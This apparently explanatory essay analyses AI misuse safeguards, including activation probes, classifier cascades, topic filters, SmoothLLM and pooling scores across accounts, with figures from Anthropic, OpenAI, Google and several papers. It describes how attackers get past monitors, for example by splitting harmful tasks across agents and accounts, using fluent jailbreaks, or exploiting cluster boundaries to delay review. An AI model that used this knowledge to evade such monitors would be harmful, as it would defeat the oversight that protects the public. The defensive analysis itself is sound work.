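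Averaging only helps with isolated spikes in the probe's scores. If the probe wrongly gives high scores to a whole paragraph from a chemistry textbook, the average will be high too. Very long windows can miss short harmful passages because the surrounding text lowers the average. In Anthropic's tests, windows of around 16 tokens worked best.

The live system uses an exponential moving average instead, which needs to store only one number between tokens:

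$$E_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}.$$

In the toy example, $\alpha = 1/4$ gives almost the same result as the window. The harmless answer's score peaks at −1, and the harmful one's just passes zero at token 6. But with $\alpha = 1/2$, the harmless answer's score peaks at +1 and the platform blocks it. A company therefore has to calibrate its threshold with the kind of averaging it will use on live traffic.

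### Penalising confident false alarms

The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training compares the score at every token with the final label. The shared opening is labelled harmful in one of the two cases, so training pulls its predicted probability of harm towards 50%, even though the opening itself is harmless.

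Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the positions where the probe's score was high:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss at position $t$, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers used $\tau = 1$.

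In an answer with averaged logits of −3, −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98% of the weight. If the answer was harmless, the loss is 2.09, compared with 0.57 if all positions counted equally, so training strongly penalizes the confident false alarm. If the answer was harmful, the loss is only 0.18 instead of 2.32, because the low scores in the opening hardly count. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful answer low scores with little penalty. This weighting suits a system that blocks the rest of an answer after one high score, however low the other scores were.

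Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and combining them worked best. The resulting probe was almost as robust as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to rely on the probe alone.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

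The final system is a cascade. The probe screens every exchange, and when its score passes a fairly low threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_\text{final} = 0.55\,z_\text{probe} + 0.45\,z_\text{classifier}.$$

Suppose the platform blocks an answer when $z_\text{final}$ is above zero, and the probe gives a logit of 3. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15 and the platform allows the answer. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.20 and the platform blocks it. So the classifier's logit can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is far enough below zero.

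In the shadow deployment that produced the 0.05% flag rate, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges were flagged. On the imaginary platform, the probe would escalate 550,000 requests a day, and all but 5,000 of them would go through. A probe that blocked answers by itself at the same threshold would block all 550,000, which would be intolerable.

The cascade also makes it more practical to use a larger second classifier, because that classifier processes only about a twentieth of the traffic. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on chemistry. An earlier cascade screened traffic with a small language model and escalated about 10% of that traffic. The small model used about 77% of the system's compute, so replacing it with a probe greatly reduced compute use.

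The drawback is that the second classifier never runs on misuse that the probe fails to escalate. If the probe escalates 98% of misuse and the combined score flags 95% of that, recall is about 93%. Improving the second classifier could raise this to 98% at most.

### Where the fall in refusals came from

Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. However, the 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts every refused query, not just harmless ones. The full comparison suggests a more complicated history. In it, compute is relative to the rebuilt 2025 system, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

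| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

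The rebuilt 2025 system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% happened before any of the new techniques were added. The fall from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. The 0.38% figure is also rather uncertain, because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

The final system doesn't have the fewest refusals either. On the imaginary platform, the cascade without a probe would raise 3,600 flags a day and the final system 5,000. Adding the probe cut compute by a factor of eight and apparently improved robustness. Anthropic could presumably raise the threshold until the two systems refused equally often, with some loss of recall.

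The robustness figures are less precise than their decimal places imply, because they are based on so few discoveries. If the final system and the rebuilt old one were equally robust, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 1 would still occur about 15% of the time, given how many attempts each system received. The bounty rules and some of the questions also changed between tests. The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, so differences between their users could explain some of the gap in refusals.

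All four systems refused less production traffic than the 0.1% target set on WildChat. For the cascade without a probe, this is partly because the second classifier was calibrated alone, and adding a screen in front of it can only reduce its flags. For the other systems, the reason may be that people say more provocative things to a free chatbot than in ordinary work. Fewer refusals are good for users, but they also mean that the company could have lowered its thresholds and caught more misuse while staying within 0.1%.

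### Why the classifiers must make different mistakes

A second classifier helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. In the toy model with two bell curves, one classifier raises 10,000 false alarms a day. Suppose its scores are averaged with those of an equally good second classifier, and the threshold is set to catch the same 90 cases of misuse. False alarms fall to about 5 a day if the random parts of the two scores are unrelated, about 830 if their correlation is 0.5, and about 4,400 if it is 0.8. If the two classifiers always agree, nothing changes. Real scores don't follow bell curves this far from the average, so the figure of 5 is unrealistic, but correlation will quickly reduce the benefit in practice too.

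Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. That makes sense, since the probe reads the served model's activations and the separate classifiers read text. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, at the same WildChat refusal rate. The researchers measured the correlations on attempted attacks, so the correlations are direct evidence that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier miss different attacks, but only indirect evidence that they raise different false alarms.

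A simpler method is to combine the classifiers' yes-or-no verdicts. An OR rule flags a request if either classifier does, and an AND rule flags it only if both do. The table compares these rules with averaging for two equally good classifiers whose errors are independent. The last column shows the misuse caught after resetting the thresholds to allow 10,000 false alarms a day.

| Rule | False alarms a day, thresholds unchanged | Misuse caught, of 100 | Misuse caught at 10,000 false alarms |
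|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Either flags (OR) | 20,000 | 99 | 98 |
| Both flag (AND) | 10 | 81 | 99 |
| Average of the scores | 62 | 97 | 99.9 |

Under OR, the false alarms of the two classifiers add up, but a company can raise both thresholds to compensate and still do much better than with one classifier. OR works poorly when a company adds a detector without adjusting the thresholds, or when the new detector catches only what the old one already caught. Averaging the classifiers' scores works best here because it uses each classifier's confidence, which a yes-or-no verdict discards.

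Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a clear example of a redundant detector. They tested a monitor for messages between AI agents on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 benign messages. It combined a language model with four text-matching rules and a check for suspicious behaviour, such as repeated probing. The rules alone caught 130 attacks and flagged 50 benign messages. Each cell below gives attacks caught, then false alarms:

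| How the monitor decides | With Gemma 4 12B | With Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419, 57 | 217, 11 |
| Any component flags (OR) | 419, 84 | 276, 58 |
| Rules and model both flag (AND) | 130, 23 | 99, 3 |
| Two trusted rules can flag, model decides the rest | 419, 57 | 232, 23 |

Combining the rules with Gemma 4 using OR added 27 false alarms and no catches, because the model had already caught everything the rules could. The rules and the model also shared 23 false alarms, compared with about 6 expected if their mistakes were independent. Both were probably reacting to benign messages that quoted attacks, which the test included on purpose.

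OR did help Qwen3, which flagged messages less readily, catching 59 more attacks but adding 47 false alarms. Recalibrating Qwen3 worked better. When Gosmar and Dahl chose lower thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half, its recall rose from 40% to 69% and its false-positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. Combining it with the other detectors using OR had raised recall on the full set only from 43% to 55%, and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 11.6%. All these false-positive rates are far too high for a large platform, but the benign messages were deliberately hard, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the exact rates.

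### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its screening classifiers look for certain topics rather than harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to work out which threat category, if any, an answer belongs to. The system blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

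An OR rule is reasonable for this screening because a mistaken flag leads only to a second check. But the topic filter does little to protect biologists from false positives. Nearly all of their work concerns biology, so nearly all of it reaches the reasoner, and whether it goes through depends on the reasoner alone. A screen for harm, as in Anthropic's cascade, should clear much ordinary biology before that stage, but it might also clear dangerous biology that OpenAI's topic filter would send to the reasoner.

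GPT-5.6's two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations, as probes do. When one of these fires, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check for harmful content. If the check finds none, the answer resumes, so a false alarm at this stage means a short wait for the user.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, the check on the prompt caught 74.9% and the check on the generated answer caught 79.8%. The overall figure probably counts cases caught by either check, since it is higher than both. If so, the system would have caught about 95% had the two checks missed cases independently. They apparently miss mostly the same cases, so checking the prompt as well as the answer adds little.

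OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this can create friction for benign users. It gives no false-positive rate, so we can't tell how much of the increase consists of innocent requests.

OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should help catch misuse, since a request that gets past one safeguard is less likely to get past the other. But the two safeguards form an OR rule, since either a refusal by the model or a block by the classifier is enough to withhold the answer. If they make different mistakes, an innocent user is exposed to both sets. Different mistakes reduce false alarms only where both safeguards must agree before the system acts, as in a cascade.

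The cybersecurity safeguards for OpenAI's next major model, Astra, were stricter still. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. The warning covers both misuse classifiers and monitors for unauthorised actions by the model.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

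Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measures how input length affects probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The study covered only inputs. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. The first three columns of results give the share of benign inputs each detector flagged.

| Detector | Short coding requests | Short security requests | Long inputs | Long attacks missed |
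|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The plain mean rarely flags long benign inputs because it rarely flags any long input, including harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens with a logit of 5 sit among 900,000 tokens at −3, the mean is still about −2.999. Taking the highest moving average fixes this dilution, but then one misread stretch anywhere in the input is enough to cause a false positive. The two probes have almost the same false-positive rate on short coding requests, so a company that tested only on those would miss the difference.

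The result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's probe. Google's moving average had $\alpha = 1/2$, the setting that let the spike through in the toy example, and Google's probe read a single layer and was trained without the weighted loss. But Anthropic cut off the exchanges in its probe experiments at 20,000 tokens, so we can't infer from them how its probe would perform on inputs 45 times as long.

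Google's better probe also takes the highest score over short windows, but it learns how much weight to give each token in a window. It reduced the false alarm rate on long inputs to 1.23% without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave each percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. Because ordinary requests are vastly more common than attacks, one missed attack still counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms at the imaginary platform's base rate of 1 in 100,000. When comparing designs, they gave false alarms on benign security questions a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary requests, so a design can score well even if most of its false alarms fall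 on security workers.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

In this system, unlike Anthropic's, a very high probe score leads to a flag without a check by a second model. This saves compute but leaves the probe's highest-scoring false positives uncorrected. Sending roughly 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse, which may be because Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the benign security requests. The margins of error were wide, and most of the settings tested were statistically indistinguishable. The work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

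### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

"Smoothing" also refers to a different technique. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of one prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A classifier then judges whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and the majority decides. Token smoothing instead averages over neighbouring parts of one exchange. Unlike pooling, neither technique uses other people's requests.

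SmoothLLM assumes that an attack stops working when a few of its characters change. This was true of attacks that rely on odd strings of machine-generated text, whose success rate fell below 1% in the original tests. It is much less true of attacks written in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 mostly fluent jailbreak prompts on six open models. On average, 13.33% succeeded without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. That difference could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that SmoothLLM didn't help. On one model, Phi-4, successes rose from 24 to 38 out of 100, but this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the largest of 30 will often be big by chance.

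Pratap and colleagues didn't measure how often SmoothLLM blocks benign requests. Voting over copies could plausibly correct a false alarm that depends on incidental spelling. It is unlikely to help a programmer whose debugging question looks like an attack, because every copy contains the same question and the classifier will tend to make the same mistake on each. Ten copies of one request also take ten times the compute, which is a lot for results that mostly agree.

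## Pooling scores over similar requests

Pooling means judging a request partly by the scores of similar requests, such as those from the same customer or on the same subject. Ten different requests of this kind can give a platform more evidence than ten altered copies of one prompt. If one request scores high and the similar ones all score low, the high score was probably a mistake. If they all score somewhat high, the group may need a closer look even though no single request does.

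A system that only rescales scores within clusters still judges each request alone.

### Accounts, clusters and windows

A platform can group requests by account, by text or by time. Pooling by account combines the scores of all requests sent from one account. The platform already knows which requests belong to which account, but a business account may include requests from thousands of people, and one person may hold several accounts.

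Pooling by cluster combines similar requests, whoever sent them. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the system groups the texts whose lists are close together. This can connect related requests from different accounts, but it also groups unrelated users together. For example, a request for help repairing a login page may well end up in the same group as a request for help attacking one.

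Pooling by window compares a batch of consecutive requests, for example 1,500, with normal traffic. It doesn't require scores for individual requests.

As with requests and sessions, false-positive rates for these units can't be compared directly, because a wrongly flagged account might have sent three requests that day or 100,000.

### The argument for pooling

Pooling scores over similar requests should help if the requests in each group are all misuse or all benign, the classifier's errors on them are largely independent, and the group is large enough. The errors then tend to cancel in the average, while the real difference between misuse and benign use remains.

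To see how much pooling can help, suppose the classifier is much weaker than the one in the earlier toy model. Benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misuse scores have the same distribution but with mean 1. The two overlap heavily, as they might when each request is a small, ordinary-looking part of a harmful project. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, at which a single score catches only 1.8% of misuse.

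The mean of ten independent scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The platform can therefore lower the threshold to 0.98 at the same false-positive rate, which raises recall to about 53%. To reach that recall with single scores, it would have to flag about 18% of benign requests. On the imaginary platform, if every request had nine such neighbours, pooling would cut false alarms from about 1.8 million a day to 10,000 without missing any more misuse.

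If each pair of scores in a group has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ scores carry as much information as

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate is $\Phi(\sqrt{n_\text{eff}} - 3.09)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives:

| Scores pooled | Recall, independent errors | Recall, correlation 0.1 | Recall, correlation 0.3 |
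|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 53% | 21% | 7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 48% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.3, pooling ten scores is as informative as pooling 2.7 independent ones. Pooling more scores can't raise that number above 3.3, so recall never gets much above 10%.

### When the premises fail

Errors can be correlated for ordinary reasons. Suppose a customer's software wraps every request in the same template, and a harmless phrase in it raises each score by half a point. About 0.5% of the customer's requests would cross the threshold if scored individually. The mean of ten scores would cross its own threshold 7% of the time, and the mean of 100 would do so 97% of the time, so pooling more of these requests makes a false alarm more likely.

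If a company set the threshold for ten scores as though they were independent, but their correlation was 0.3, it would flag 5.4% of benign groups instead of its target of 0.1%. It can avoid this by calibrating on whole groups from real traffic, which include the misleading templates. But this raises the threshold to 1.88, which is why recall in the table is only 7%.

Similar requests may also have different labels. If one misuse request is grouped with nine benign ones, the group's mean score barely changes, and the chance of a flag falls from 1.8% to 0.3%. Pooling therefore makes a lone attacker harder to catch than scoring each request separately. If the group is flagged, nine of its ten requests are benign.

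Finally, a request on a rare topic may have no neighbours. The threshold has to depend on the size of the group, since applying the ten-score threshold of 0.98 to single requests would flag 16% of the benign ones. With the correct threshold for single requests, recall returns to 1.8%. Pooling therefore doesn't help an honest researcher in an obscure field, or the platform if that field is dangerous.

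This last premise is hard to satisfy when misuse is rare. If the imaginary platform's 100 daily cases come from 100 people with unrelated aims, there is no group of ten to find. Pooling can help only when misuse repeats, whether because one person returns many times, several accounts share a project, or different people use the same trick.

### The mean, the maximum and the top few

The mean suits groups in which everyone has the same label. A system can also take the maximum score in a group, or add up its $k$ highest scores. Here are some invented groups, scored from 0 to 1, with $k$ = 3:

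| Group | Mean | Maximum | Sum of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless requests, one misread (one at 0.9, nine at 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Three parts of an attack among seven harmless requests (three at 0.6, seven at 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ten routine security requests (all at 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 harmless requests, three misread (three at 0.9, the rest at 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

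The mean ranks the routine security work highest, and the maximum ranks groups with a single misread request highest. Among the groups of ten, only the sum of the top three scores puts the attack first. This sum leaves out the harmless requests that would dilute the mean, and one bad score isn't enough to produce a high sum.

The bell-curve model shows the same trade-off, with each rule set to flag 0.1% of benign groups of ten. When all ten requests are misuse and score 1 on average, the mean catches 53% of groups and the maximum catches 3%. When only one is misuse but scores 3 on average, the mean catches 1.6% and the maximum catches 24%. With three such requests, the best of the rules I compared flags groups with at least three high scores, which is similar to using the top-three sum. It catches 63%, against 55% for the maximum and 40% for the mean.

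As the last row of the table shows, a large group contains more extreme scores by chance alone. In the bell-curve model, the three highest scores among 1,000 benign requests average about 3, and the three highest among ten misuse requests average about 2.1. A fixed threshold on the top three would therefore flag the large benign group first. The threshold has to rise with the size of the group, or the system has to limit how many requests it picks the top three from.

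### Remembering the worst requests of an account

The rule for pooling scores within an account determines what the system keeps from earlier requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of tests for defences that keep a memory of earlier requests. They simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. Some of the harmful users' prompts were fragments of questions that well-guarded models refuse. The fragments counted as benign came from questions on related hazardous subjects that models readily answer, so the two kinds were hard to tell apart.

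A version of Llama Guard trained on such fragments scored each prompt. The system kept each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, and a language model read them together to judge the user. Reading the most recent prompts instead is simpler, and it worked when half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. When harmful prompts were rare, newer harmless ones soon replaced them in the set being read.

With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a judge that could interpret 30 prompts at once.

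The precision figures are weaker evidence than the AUROC figures that the memory helped. At 90% recall, with one harmful prompt in 1,000, precision was 0.3% for single prompts and 13.9% with the memory. The paper lists a "false-positive rate" of 86.1% for the memory, but this is one minus precision, not the share of innocent users flagged. The comparison also seems to switch units from prompts to users, and harmful users are more common than harmful prompts. If no user sent more than 400 prompts, then at a rate of one harmful prompt in 1,000, most "harmful" users had sent nothing harmful yet, so a system could catch 90% of them only by flagging nearly everybody.

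### Pooling across accounts while users wait

Per-account memory doesn't help when related requests come from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this situation. They first created test attacks in which AI agents on separate accounts each did an ordinary-looking part of a hacking exercise. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

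Their own monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, and the system compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster.
3. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the system updates the centre. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
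4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations in order of score, without exact duplicates. If the $k$ highest scores add up to more than a threshold, and at least $k$ earlier conversations each have a high enough score, the system escalates the request. It also escalates a request whose own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal.
5. A language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

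Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the monitor took hardly any longer than a standard monitor, because only escalated requests had to wait for the last step.

Removing exact duplicates partly solves the template problem. It prevents a single request that a program sends 1,000 times from filling all the top places, but a template with a different customer name in each copy could still fill them. The instructions for the last step also tell the model to treat a pattern that recurs across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. This is sensible if the sessions are independent, but ten employees using the same debugging tool would look like ten pieces of evidence.

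To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in streams of benign conversations, mostly from coding agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and measured the false-positive rate as the share of benign conversations in which it refused a request.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor: attacks caught, false positives | Pooling monitor: attacks caught, false positives |
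|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0%, 2.72% | 81.1–87.2%, 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | 55%, 1.47% | 65.8%, 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | 85%, 9.01% | 85.0%, 4.30% |

The last row is the most direct evidence here that pooling reduces false alarms. Pooling cut them by about half at the same recall. The rates are still very high for a commercial platform. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 benign conversations refused, more than the total number of harmful ones. Misuse is also about 1,000 times rarer on the imaginary platform than in this stream.

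Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the gain in recall is 6 to 12 points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one, at different false-positive rates. There is still good reason to expect it, because more benign traffic puts more misread requests into each cluster, and these can outrank real misuse. The tenfold growth in the test is also small compared with the increase from a test stream to a live platform.

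Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory long enough to cause many false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters and passes only the most suspicious entries to the last step. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that people repeated with small changes, even when they switched accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but more activity within one long conversation soon stopped making a difference.

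### Acting on a single neighbour

Waiting for several suspicious requests before stepping in protects innocent users from a single classifier error, but it lets a real attacker get more answers first. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how many similar requests a system should require. They assumed that the platform couldn't tell who had sent each request. Their test attacks split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, and a defence succeeded if it blocked at least one of them.

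TwinGate has no suspicion score. Sun and colleagues trained an embedding model on questions with known harmful goals, so that parts of the same goal would land close together even when their texts had little in common. The system blocks a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. With false positives kept below 0.2% of benign requests, the required number of neighbours had this effect:

| Close neighbours required | Harmful goals interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
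|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

A stricter rule should produce fewer false alarms and so allow a looser definition of "close". Here that didn't make up for the lost detections, probably because many goals had too few parts. The result doesn't contradict the case for top-$k$ sums, which work best when a group contains several strong signals.

A system that acts on a single neighbour needs some protection for innocent people who ask the same thing. TwinGate uses a second, ordinary embedding model to find near-repeats. If a new request closely matches an earlier one, it inherits the earlier decision and skips the test for harmful goals. Removing this step made the trade-off between recall and false positives clearly worse, even though the test data had no repeated requests. The step should matter more in live traffic, where people ask the same questions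 all the time. But inheritance also means that if the system wrongly blocks a common question once, it will keep blocking it.

A false-positive rate of 0.2% would mean up to 20,000 false alarms a day on the imaginary platform. The real number could be higher, because Sun and colleagues removed every benign request that a version of Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. Those are the requests that another safety system is most likely to flag by mistake.

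The system is fast enough for practical use. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, because one processor could hold about 6 million past requests, or about 14 hours of the imaginary platform's traffic. By merging similar entries, the system kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the requests, so the same memory would cover more than two days of traffic.

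### Comparing a window with normal traffic

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single request because nothing in it is harmful. One example is distillation, also called model extraction, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers to thousands of ordinary questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for it by comparing a window of 1,500 requests with a reference sample of benign traffic. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

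$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(\text{window},\text{window}) + \bar k(\text{reference},\text{reference}) - 2\,\bar k(\text{window},\text{reference}),$$

where $\bar k$ is the average similarity between requests drawn from the two samples. If the window resembles normal traffic, the three terms nearly cancel. If its requests resemble each other more than they resemble the reference, the result is positive.

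Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of comparisons between benign samples, so they needed no examples of extraction. The measured false alarm rate was 0.3% of benign windows, lower than the 5% this threshold might suggest. The final score averages 20 comparisons, so it probably varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

Detection depended on how much of the window came from the attacker. The test caught 59% of windows with 5% extraction requests, 93.7% with 10%, and all of them with 25% or more. Window size was just as important, because pooling needs enough neighbours. In a smaller set of experiments with 5% extraction requests, the test caught 1.2% of windows of 100 requests and 74.4% of windows of 1,500.

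The 0.3% false positive rate is per window. The hypothetical platform would fill about 6,700 windows a day, so it would get about 20 false alarms. That is far fewer than 10,000, but each alarm would cover 1,500 requests, for a total of 30,000. Random windows also wouldn't work for rare misuse, because at one case in 100,000 requests, the average window would contain 0.015 cases, and the test needs dozens. The method is useful for single accounts or suspected groups that send a lot of traffic.

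The test also needs a clean reference sample. When 1% of the reference was extraction requests, detection of windows containing 5% extraction requests fell from about 60% to 31%. When 5% of the reference was extraction requests, the test flagged 63% of clean windows and 0.3% of windows with the same 5% mixture, because the contaminated windows matched the reference and the clean ones did not.

Even a clean reference can be misleading, because normal traffic changes. Liu and colleagues drew their benign windows at random from the same collections as the reference, which makes the task easier. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied an MMD test to weekly WildChat traffic with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Khilar's own detector was better calibrated, but it flagged people running a maths benchmark from several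 accounts about as often as it flagged real distillation.

### Whom a group's flag should affect

A flag on a group of requests is evidence that the group contains misuse, but much weaker evidence that any particular request is misuse. Suppose a group holds 1,000 requests, 20 of them misuse, and the system correctly flags it. Blocking the whole group would stop all 20 but also block 980 legitimate requests.

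The platform would do better to treat a flag on the cluster as a change in the base rate. Across the whole platform, a flag from the classifier in the first example raised the odds of misuse to only about 1 to 111. Inside this cluster the odds start at 1 to 49, so the same flag raises them to about 18 to 1. If the platform blocks only the requests in the cluster that the classifier also flags, it stops 18 cases of misuse and about one innocent request. A request in the cluster that the classifier doesn't flag has only a 0.2% chance of being misuse, so the platform can allow it.

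This calculation is optimistic, because the classifier's errors may have drawn attention to the cluster. If its false-positive rate on this topic is 5%, as it was for the security workers in the earlier example, it flags 49 innocent requests along with the 18 harmful ones, and precision falls from 95% to 27%. The platform should therefore look for other evidence before it does more than refuse a request. The monitor from Brown and colleagues decides only on the current request, which seems the right default.

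Pooling scores over similar requests subjects an honest user to closer scrutiny because of what strangers did. A shop administrator who asks about security holes might get an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, after several thieves have sent similar requests. The administrator did nothing differently and has no way to know what changed. A company can defend this when the possible harm is severe and the refusal is brief, but closing the administrator's account on the same evidence is much harder to defend.

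The same problem arises when many people share an account. OpenAI asks businesses to send a "safety identifier" for each end user. If its systems detect enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily revoke access for the affected user alone, or for the entire organisation if the business doesn't send identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations even if it sends them.

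Customers have complained about actions against whole groups. Alvarez (2025), in *Unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported that Microsoft's Azure service had blocked an entire resource, possibly because medical students had uploaded study material with explicit terminology. Alvarez expected the service to refuse only the offending request. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at one company and later restored them, apparently after a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. In the suspension notice, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning*, Anthropic said its team had reviewed the automated signals. Nothing public shows that pooled scores caused either case, but both show how many people one mistake can affect when the response covers everyone in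 a group.

### What pooling costs in privacy

A system that scores each request alone can discard it immediately, but pooling requires keeping records for at least as long as the misuse it is meant to catch. If a project unfolds over three weeks, a system that keeps records for two days will have only part of it at any time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such records indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles, and they present their merging of old entries partly as a way to retain less.

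How much the memory reveals depends on the design. TwinGate compares lists of numbers, which are less readable than the original texts but still carry much of their meaning. The monitor from Brown and colleagues keeps extracts from suspicious conversations and shows extracts from several users to a language model. If most of these conversations are innocent, so are most of the people whose words the model reads. A hospital or law firm might reasonably object. If a customer's contract requires the platform to delete each request immediately, the platform cannot pool that customer's requests.

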